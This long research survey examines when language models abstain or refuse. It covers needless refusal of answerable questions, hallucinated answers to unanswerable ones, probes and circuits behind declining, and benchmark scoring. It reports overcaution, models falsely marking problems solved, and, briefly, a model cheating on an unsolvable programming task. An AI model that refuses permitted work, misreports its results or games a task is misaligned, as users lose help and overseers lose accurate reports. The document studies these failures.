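Because models can abstain in many ways, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another language model, judged whether each response abstained. Its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces the judge's instructions, which include a label for whether the question calls for abstention. That label could bias its judgments in borderline cases.

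The definition of abstention is also broad enough to include partial answers and answers with caveats, so a model can "abstain" and still give an answer. A similar judge prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) counts "making assumptions, or pointing out the issues in the user's questions" as abstention.

Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. They also measured precision, the share of abstentions that are on unanswerable questions, and found it generally high. This suggests that needless abstention was uncommon, but precision depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. In a sample that *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) drew from the benchmark, 44.7% were. At that share, a model with 60% recall and 90% precision would abstain on 5.4% of the answerable questions.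 If only 5% of questions in ordinary use were unanswerable, a model with the same abstention rates would make about 63% of its abstentions on answerable questions.

### Does reasoning training reduce abstention?

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises.

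When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics questions and fell on another. They also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Its abstention fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the final answer decides the reward. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six pairs of models and also found that the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered.

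Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*. They wrote more than 1,000 flawed problems, each matched with its solvable original, and scored models on whether they identified the flaw. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.82 out of 1, against 0.59 for DeepSeek-V3, its closest non-reasoning relative. Grok-3-Reasoning scored 0.89 and GPT-4o 0.61.

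The type of flaw may explain the difference. About two thirds of Ma and colleagues' problems contain a false assumption or a contradiction, and only about 12% lack information. In one, Zaid spends two thirds of a $6,000 salary on rent, donates three quarters of the rest and gives $700 to a daughter. The result is −$200, a sign that something is wrong, although a reader could also fairly answer that Zaid is $200 short. When a condition is missing, a model can assume a value and complete the calculation without seeing any such sign. Longer reasoning would therefore help models find contradictions but not necessarily missing information. No study has tested this by giving the same models both kinds of flaw at equal difficulty.

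### The hallucination tax

Song and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning affected abstention in four small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their standard training used about 40,000 solvable competition problems and rewarded only correct answers, so abstaining earned no reward. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The researchers call this loss the "hallucination tax" and report that it could exceed 80% of a model's original abstention rate.

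They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. These were the results after each kind of training:

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems: standard → with 10% | Accuracy on GSM8K: standard → with 10% | Accuracy on AMC 2023: standard → with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
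| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

GSM8K contains school word problems, and AMC 2023 contains 40 harder competition problems. Song and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, but they don't report how often the models replied "I don't know" to solvable problems, so it isn't clear how much of the loss was over-abstention. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost the most on AMC 2023 but barely learned to abstain, so needless abstention is an unlikely cause of that drop. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's five-point loss on GSM8K is about 66 of 1,320 problems, which could be wrong answers, needless abstentions or both.

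Training on a larger share of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy on solvable ones more. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems was about 45% when half of the training set was unanswerable, compared with 55% when none of it was. When only 1% was unanswerable, the models hardly learned to abstain.

Although the added training problems were all mathematical, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But the result is hard to interpret because they didn't test the model on answerable factual questions. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%.

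### Erring knowingly

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on 1,000 of the problems that Song and colleagues had altered to make them unanswerable. One original problem defines a ⊗ b as a²/b and asks for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)], which is −2/3. The altered version leaves out the definition. In the paper's example of a failure, the model treats ⊗ as addition and answers 0.

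The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. Liu and colleagues found three kinds of response:

| Model | Correct abstention | Hallucinated answer | No conclusion within 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% | 29.3% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.4% | 23.5% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35.0% | 27.0% | 38.0% |
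| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 18.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.5% | 17.0% | 30.6% |

In the last kind, called "cognitive fixation", the model goes over the same gap repeatedly, sometimes after noting that information is missing, until it runs out of space. The user gets neither a false answer nor a useful "I don't know". Cognitive fixation was more common than a hallucinated answer for all five models.

To find out whether the models had recognised the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. The models correctly abstained at least once in 53% to 85% of the responses that had reached no conclusion, and in 19% to 47% of those with hallucinated answers. When asked why the question was unanswerable, the models nearly always gave a correct reason.

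"Knowingly" is too strong here. The request for a reason revealed that the question had no answer, and repeated interruptions gave the model many chances to abstain. At a typical interruption in a response that ended in a hallucination, the models abstained only 6% to 37% of the time.

The probes give better evidence. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most probes identified the unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. So the activations carry information about answerability that the final answer often doesn't reflect. That information may come partly from doubts the model has already written down, since accuracy rose as the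 reasoning went on.

The proposed remedy uses a probe to monitor the model. When the probe's estimate of how likely the question is to be unanswerable passes a threshold, the software adds a warning that information may be missing, tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it is, and cuts the reasoning short. Liu and colleagues tested this on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems. Converted to counts and summed over the five models, their percentages amount to 529 more correct abstentions and 19 fewer correct answers. If a correct abstention is as valuable as a correct answer, the remedy is worthwhile when more than about 3.5% of questions are unanswerable.

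Both the warning and the early cutoff matter. When the researchers cut the reasoning short without the warning, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B hallucinated on 35% of the unanswerable problems, up from 25% with no intervention. Forcing the model to finish when it was stuck turned some of its non-answers into false answers.

They also tried intervening whenever the model replied "I don't know" at an interruption, without a probe. In all three models tested, this produced fewer correct abstentions than the probe and lower accuracy on answerable problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 58.1%, but only to 60.9% with the probe. This suggests that models sometimes say "I don't know" partway through problems they would go on to solve, so intervening on every such reply would cause over-abstention.

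### Flawed research questions

Edited problems can be artificial. *Soohak* avoids this by using 99 questions that mathematicians had submitted in good faith and reviewers had rejected as contradictory, incomplete or without a unique answer. No model correctly diagnosed more than half of them, averaged over three attempts:

| Model | Flawed questions diagnosed | Hard solvable questions answered correctly |
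|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 41.4% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 8.0% |

More computing effort helped GPT-OSS-120B with solvable questions but not with flawed ones. When the model reasoned harder and could write longer responses, the share of hard questions it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, but the share of flawed questions it diagnosed at least once fell from 60.6% to 55.6%.

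GLM-5 may lead because it is better at recognising flawed problems, or simply because it labels more problems as flawed. Its results on the solvable questions can't show which, because those questions aren't repaired versions of the flawed ones, and *Soohak* doesn't report how often GLM-5 wrongly called solvable questions ill-posed.

### Impossible programming requests

The most direct evidence on wrongful refusal comes from coding requests. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy. Some require something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an unlimited stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others name a software package that doesn't exist. The researchers also wrote 91 solvable controls by slightly changing impossible requests, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one that does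 the same job.

Seventeen open-weight models each received all 361 requests. On the impossible ones, the models hallucinated 54% of the time and refused 31%. The other responses were sound answers that didn't need a refusal, such as ones that corrected a misspelled package name. On the solvable controls, only one of 1,547 responses was a wrongful refusal, and 95% were correct. The models' failure to refuse impossible requests did not come from a general reluctance to refuse.

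The count of one excludes responses that were cut off before reaching an answer. MiniMax-M3 used up its 16,384 output tokens without answering 8 of the 91 controls, and Dasu and colleagues classed such responses as failed output, not refusals. Adding them gives at least 9 unanswered controls, still only 0.6% of the total. When the researchers repeated all 28 requests on which MiniMax-M3 had run out of tokens, with a limit eight times as high, it finished 23. Some of the non-answers that Liu and colleagues recorded at 10,000 tokens might also have ended in an answer or an abstention with a higher limit.

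Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities but only somewhat better at recognising invented packages and features. The smallest models hallucinated on 84% of requests for mathematical impossibilities and the largest on 32%. For invented packages and features, the rates were 88% and 61%. This makes sense because a model can work out a contradiction from the request itself but has to look up whether a package exists.

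Dasu and colleagues also counted a response as a hallucination if it warned that the task might be impossible but supplied the code anyway. AbstentionBench's broader definition could count the same response as an abstention, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

Recent models still produce such mixed responses. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a problem about a beam resting on a surface, in which a gauge reading contradicts the other information given. GPT-6-Astra reported that it could not solve the problem and explained the contradiction. Claude Fable 5.1 also noted the contradiction but marked the problem as solved and gave an answer that ignored the reading. A program that read only the status would miss the warning in Claude's explanation.

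### Why solvable controls matter

A model that always replies "I don't know" gets full marks on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions. *DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) has 150 trick prompts, including 50 unanswerable questions. Instructions that included permission to abstain raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on those 50 from 12% to 82%. Without matching solvable questions, we can't tell whether the same instructions would also have made it decline questions that do have answers. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) has the same limitation, because all 274 of its problems have missing or conflicting conditions.

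The studies that do include solvable questions report different things about them:

| Study | Solvable questions | Result on them |
|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Answerable questions alongside the unanswerable ones | Abstention precision generally high |
| Song and colleagues | Five sets of mathematics problems | Accuracy mostly fell, by up to 10 points; needless abstentions not reported |
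| Liu and colleagues | As many answerable as unanswerable problems | 19 fewer correct answers in 1,420; needless abstentions not reported |
| Ma and colleagues | The original of every flawed problem | Small losses of accuracy after prompting or further training |
| Dasu and colleagues | 91 small edits of impossible requests | 1 wrongful refusal in 1,547 responses |

Accuracy alone can't reveal over-abstention, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both count as incorrect. Ma and colleagues, for example, told Qwen2.5-7B to solve problems "with criticism". Its score for identifying flaws rose from 44% to 67%, while its accuracy on the original, sound problems fell from 88.4% to 87.0%. The 1.4-point drop could come from new errors or from the model calling sound problems flawed. The model may also have abstained needlessly on problems it used to get wrong but could have solved on another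 attempt, which wouldn't change its accuracy.

The results also depend on how the judge labels responses. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tests both solvable and unsolvable problems, but its judge has only two labels, "solved" and "unsolvable". It labels a failed attempt "solved" unless the model concludes that the problem can't be solved. The labels therefore show when a model wrongly claims that a problem is impossible, but not when it gives up without making that claim.

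Another limit is that Dasu and colleagues' controls were ordinary programming tasks that the models nearly always completed, so there was little reason to abstain. In the logic tests, models abstained more as proofs grew longer, and the prompts explicitly offered "Unknown" as an answer. A low refusal rate on easy code therefore doesn't show that the same models would rarely abstain on hard proofs.

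Both Song and colleagues and Liu and colleagues could partly fill this gap without running another model. Their prompts told models to put "I don't know" in a marked box, so a short program could count how often that answer appears in the responses to solvable problems.

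## Inside the model: signals that decide between answering and declining

To learn why a model declines, and not just how often, some researchers have traced the computation inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, declines by default in a conversation, and that familiar names suppress this default.

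### What a feature is

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, are hard to interpret because each one is usually involved in many unrelated things. So Lindsey and colleagues trained a more interpretable network to imitate part of Haiku's computation. It has 30 million features, each inactive on most text and often responding to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. The researchers name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it.

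The researchers switch a feature off by running the original model, removing the feature's pattern from the activations, and letting the computation continue. They switch one on by adding its pattern. Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that those features represented the state.

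The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

### An unknown name and a famous one

The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku could not identify a sports figure by that name, and it apologised and declined to answer. One group of features pushed towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features outweighed it. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate the "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation.

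With Michael Jordan, the name activates "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly:

- Switching on the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. This turned a correct abstention into a hallucination.
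- Weakening the same features in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". This was an over-abstention, since Haiku had just answered the question correctly.
- Switching on the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan question was not enough to make Haiku decline.

The third result did not fit the explanation. The researchers also had to change the features far more than they vary naturally, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

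The same features help explain a hallucination that occurred without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that Karpathy did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, but forcing the "known answer" features on made it invent one, so declining had probably been right.

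### Too little suppression, or too much

The arrangement can fail in both directions. Let D be the default push towards declining, U the extra push from an unfamiliar name, and S the suppression from features for familiar things. Suppose that the model declines when what remains is above some level T:

D + U − S > T, and so S < D + U − T.

If the model knows the answer but S falls below this limit, it over-abstains. If it doesn't know the answer but S is above the limit, it hallucinates. (This is a simplification, since Lindsey and colleagues did not measure these quantities.)

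Lowering D would reduce over-abstention but cause more hallucinations. Reducing both requires S to depend more on whether the model has learned the particular fact. In the Karpathy example, S seems to have depended on the name instead.

| | Model knows the fact | Model doesn't know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | Jordan's sport: correct answer | Karpathy's paper: hallucination |
| **Unfamiliar name** | Predicted over-abstention | Batkin's sport: correct abstention |

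The study has no natural example for the bottom left cell. It produced over-abstention only by artificially weakening features, so its evidence for over-abstention is weaker than its evidence for hallucination.

### Do the features matter at their normal strength?

Artificially changing a model's internal activations by a large enough amount can alter its behaviour through routes it doesn't normally use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested for this with features for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

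Greatly increasing the unknown-name feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unfamiliar things. On 400 new questions, Che and Li instead changed the feature only at the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Setting it far above that range raised abstention by 12 points.

They also compared 148 pairs of questions, each with one question about a known subject and one about an unknown subject. The model abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown subjects. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from each unknown-subject question into its known-subject partner reproduced only 12% of that difference, an effect that again could not be distinguished from zero. The test can detect effects at natural values, since setting a direction for refusing instructions to its usual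 level raised refusals by 29 points.

Another experiment comes close to the case missing from the table. Che and Li asked about the same thing by its common name and by a rare alias, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with common names, so some of the knowledge was present but harder to retrieve through the alias. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the alias prompt recovered nearly all of the gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it. Because they measured accuracy, the answers lost with the alias could have been errors or abstentions.

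These results show that making a model decline by pushing a feature is weak evidence that the feature normally makes it decline. They don't refute the account of Haiku, because Haiku is a different model and the researchers changed groups of its features together.

### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that determine whether a model answers or declines. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, half answerable and half unanswerable.

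Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible one. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 words that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and counted every other word as the start of an answer. Their margin is

Δ = (highest score for an answering word) − (highest score for an abstaining word).

The model leans towards answering when Δ is zero or more, and towards abstaining when it is negative. The sign of Δ matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases. Δ therefore predicts abstention much better than the layer probe on Olmo-3, which barely separated abstentions from wrong answers.

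Averaging the published figures over the ten models gives these error rates:

| Question set | Why some questions are unanswerable | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | No definitive answer exists | 24% | 33% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage doesn't contain the answer | 22% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | One of several needed documents is missing | 42% | 10% |

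On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, needless abstention seems to have been a bigger problem than hallucination, the focus of the paper's subtitle. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 74% of the answerable questions and answered only 1.6% of the unanswerable ones. Some of the abstentions on answerable questions may have been sensible, because the test didn't check whether the model could have answered correctly.

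To find the components behind Δ, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of about 80 candidates per model. The candidates were attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks that process the information at each word. They adjusted the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a second pressure pushed all the gates open in one run and closed in another. The components whose gates resisted this pressure formed the circuit, which contained 16 to 64 components per model, typically about 5% of the model's components.

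Nguyen and colleagues labelled some of these components "commitment-promoting" and others "abstention-promoting". The commitment-promoting components tended to be in earlier layers. They conclude that a push towards answering builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

The labels are misleading, however, because the method sorts components by how their effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. A component that pushes towards abstention only on unanswerable questions helps to separate the two, so the method labels it commitment-promoting. This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components, which should have made the models abstain more, instead switched 31.7% of all test questions from abstention to an answer and only 3.4% the other way.

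The commitment components help Δ separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing them lowered Δ's separation score by 0.17, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the same number of other components lowered it by 0.07.

### Pushing the circuit and reading it

Nguyen and colleagues also amplified the components' outputs by a factor of up to three. In a separate experiment, they left the models unchanged and trained a small network to read the circuit and decide whether to answer.

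| Change | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| Amplify commitment components | 21.0% | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| Amplify abstention components | 41.5% | 19.7% | 30.6% |
| Let the trained network decide | 12.7% | about 24.5% | 18.6% |

(The 24.5% follows from the reported accuracy of 81.4% and the equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.)

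Amplifying either group of components reduced one type of error but increased the other by about as much. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, amplifying the commitment components added about 1.1 hallucinations for every needless abstention it removed. That ratio is optimistic because some of the new answers to answerable questions may have been wrong.

The trained network reduced both errors by making better use of information already in the model. A similar network trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit was right only 69% of the time, about the same as the unaided models. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses a model's activations without singling out a circuit, reached 79%. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on finding this particular circuit.

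Extreme amplification gave a less convincing result. Multiplying the commitment components' output by 100 almost eliminated needless abstention, while doing the same to the abstention components left hallucination at about 27%. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention signal is inherently weaker. But the scoring could produce the same pattern, because it counts any first word outside the list of 17 as an answer, even if such a large change made the model write nonsense.

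### Steering on mathematics and safety

Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it generates text. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tested steering on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems. They used one pattern that tracks whether a problem is solvable and another that tracks whether the model's response treats it as solvable.

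Steering Qwen3-4B-Instruct towards "unsolvable" at every step raised its abstention rate on solvable problems from about 1% to roughly 60% to 80% at high steering strengths. Steering only at steps where a probe already indicated that the problem was unsolvable kept needless abstention low, and the model still abstained more on the unsolvable problems. Liu and colleagues used a probe in a similar way to trigger warnings on unanswerable mathematics.

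The result did not carry over to Gemma 4 31B or Llama 3.1 8B, where steering shifted the internal patterns as intended but had no detectable effect on abstention.

A pattern that controls one kind of declining can also affect another. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared how Qwen3-4B handles ambiguous questions, questions about invented things, and harmful requests. For each kind, they built a pattern from 64 pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant phrase, such as a real or an invented book title. Adding one of these patterns in the middle layers could make the model decline more often, including on questions it should have answered.

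The three patterns overlapped slightly, with similarities of 0.09 to 0.19, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In one example, the model did not recognise a film character and said it was unsure. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the harmful-request pattern, it invented an actress who had played the part. This overlap might help explain why Goedecke's edit to remove safety refusals also stopped a small model from calling a puzzle too hard.

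The overlap doesn't amount to a single mechanism for declining. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one pattern was enough to control safety refusals, but even five could not reliably control refusals in general contexts. *Dr. No* (2026) found that abstention features in models that read images worked better for some kinds of unanswerable questions than for others.

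### Giving up on long problems

Most of this evidence concerns short factual questions, where the answer depends on whether the model recognises what it is being asked about. A model may abandon a proof even though it recognised everything in the problem, because it judged that its approach was failing.

The closest test so far is *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026), which looked in Qwen3-8B for a signal of whether the current approach is likely to succeed. It used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule. The signal is the difference between the model's activations just after the text satisfies the rule and just before.

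They then applied the pattern to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students. Steering towards success made the model backtrack less, as measured by phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually". It also made the model more likely to reply "yes" when asked whether its partial solution would turn out correct. Steering away from success had the opposite effects.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the signal helps determine whether the model persists with an approach or changes it. But changing approach is different from giving up, and a hard proof may require it. They measured backtracking, not abstention, so the experiment doesn't show whether a low signal eventually makes a model stop.

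Timing is another reason to doubt that the commit-abstain circuit explains these cases. Nguyen and colleagues measured Δ before the first word of the response. In *TopoBench* (2026), a set of hard spatial puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 explicitly gave up in 464 of 900 attempts, always after writing at least about 22,000 tokens. Whatever caused it to give up probably developed while it was working on the puzzle.

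Other signals may affect what a model does when it can't solve a task. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that strengthening activity patterns related to desperation made a model more likely to cheat on a programming task it couldn't solve.

To test directly whether a signal causes over-abstention, researchers could use long problems that a model sometimes solves and sometimes abandons. They could change the signal within its natural range just before the model usually stops, then count correct solutions, wrong solutions and abstentions. If the signal does cause over-abstention, the change should produce more correct solutions as well as longer attempts.

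## How benchmark scoring rewards guessing or caution

Developers use benchmark scores to decide which training methods to keep and which version of a model to release. Most benchmarks mark each response right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns the same zero as a false answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025; revised version in Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this scoring keeps models guessing.

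### Why a guess never scores less

A right-or-wrong test sets the penalty L for an error at zero, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose model A abstains whenever it is unsure, and model B is identical except that it guesses. B will get the higher score on every such test, so developers who choose models by score will keep B.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern and appear rarely in the training data, so the model can't learn them reliably. Later training could teach it to abstain on questions about these facts, but right-or-wrong scoring gives developers little reason to do this.

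The argument about incentives is sound, but the paper includes no experiment in which developers select models under two scoring systems and compare the results. Song and colleagues' finding that models abstained less when only correct answers were rewarded is consistent with the argument. However, some models abstain on more than half of a test. They would hardly ever abstain if scores were the only influence, so other parts of their training must encourage abstention.

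Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards to see how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, both multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even on WildBench, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but they are influential because developers quote many of them when releasing models.

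### When right-or-wrong scoring rewards caution

The argument that guessing always scores better than abstaining holds only if abstaining is never the correct answer. Abstaining is sometimes correct on BBQ, a test of social bias that Kalai and colleagues mention. For example, it is the correct response to a question that asks who planted a bomb, given only that a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene.

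The logic sets FLD and FOLIO also contain items whose correct label is "unknown". Suppose that True, False and Unknown are equally common, and that a model finds the proof or disproof for 40% of the statements that have one. When it finds neither, the probability that the statement really is undetermined is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.6) ≈ 45%,

compared with about 27% each for True and False. "Unknown" is therefore the best guess, even though it will be wrong 55% of the time. A developer who selected models by accuracy on such a test would favour those that answer "Unknown" whenever they fail to find a proof. This might contribute to the over-abstention that Ling and colleagues found, though nobody has traced it to this cause.

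### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions. Its grader sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers with few incorrect ones. But developers often report only accuracy.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page that accompanied the paper, gives the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for two of the company's smaller reasoning models. The scores below subtract L points for each wrong answer.

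| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Withheld | 52% | 1% |
| Score at L = 0 | 22 | **24** |
| Score at L = 1 | **−4** | −51 |
| Score at L = 3 | **−56** | −201 |
| Score at L = 9 | **−212** | −651 |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy but nearly three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses L points, the two models' scores are equal when 22 − 26L = 24 − 75L, which gives L = 2/49, or about 0.04. So o4-mini is better only if a correct answer gains more than about 24 times what an error loses.

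GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, yet its score falls below zero once L, the penalty for a wrong answer, exceeds 22/26, or about 0.85. At L = 1 it would have scored higher by answering nothing, so by that standard it still answered too many questions.

Some of the abstentions could still have hidden correct answers. The Nature version of the paper provides a way to check, because Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to make a best guess because errors cost nothing. (They call the first model GPT-5-mini. They also used default settings through an outside service, which may be why their figures differ from OpenAI's.)

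| | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from abstaining more often.

The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer another 61.7% of the questions. If its other answers stayed about the same, it got about 9% of these right (5.8% of all questions) and the rest wrong (55.9%). Answering them is worthwhile only if L is below about 0.10. Most of GPT-5-mini's abstentions were therefore sensible, unlike those on the logic problems, where Ling and colleagues estimated that models could have solved about a third of the items they declined.

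Claude Opus 4.5, tested in a separate experiment in the same article, seems to have withheld more answers that it knew. Telling it to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. It had abstained on about 33% of the questions, so at least a quarter of its additional answers were probably correct.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the cost of an error in the question itself. Their 2025 version tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and states the matching penalty for a mistake, t/(1 − t). (For a target of 75%, the paper misprints the penalty of 3 as 2.)

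The Nature version calls this an "open rubric." The proposal is to add it to existing benchmarks instead of creating new hallucination tests, since a few such tests have little influence while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

They tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using a simple way to reduce hallucination. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, the software released the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The published scores imply these results when the prompt did not mention a penalty:

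| Model | Correct → with check | Wrong → with check | Check pays when L is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.30 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but would adopt it for all four at L = 1. The check also causes some over-abstention, because it removes some correct answers that the models had already found.

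When the prompt stated the penalty for wrong answers, the check improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The improvement at zero comes partly from the design, because at that penalty the software never abstained and instead had the model pick the better of its two answers. That result therefore shows that developers can adapt a method to the penalty when it is stated, but it does not show that abstaining does not reduce accuracy.

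### Abstaining on the right questions

The share of questions on which a model abstains doesn't show whether it abstains on the right ones. A developer can double that share by telling the model to be careful, without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index, where "refusal" means abstaining on factual questions, not refusing for safety reasons. For each question, a model has some probability of abstaining and some probability of being wrong if it has to answer. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between these two probabilities across questions. It is 1 if the model is always likelier to abstain on the questions it is likelier to get wrong, 0 if there is no relationship, and negative if the model tends to abstain on the questions it knows.

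A single run doesn't reveal these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two runs. In the first, the model may abstain. In the second, it must answer every question it declined. This sorts the questions into four groups, according to whether the model first abstained and whether its answer was right. The researchers then assume that the tendencies to abstain and to be wrong follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, find the correlation ρ that best fits the four counts, and convert it with the formula

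Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Four invented models show how this works. Each faces 100 questions and would get 50 right if it had to answer them all.

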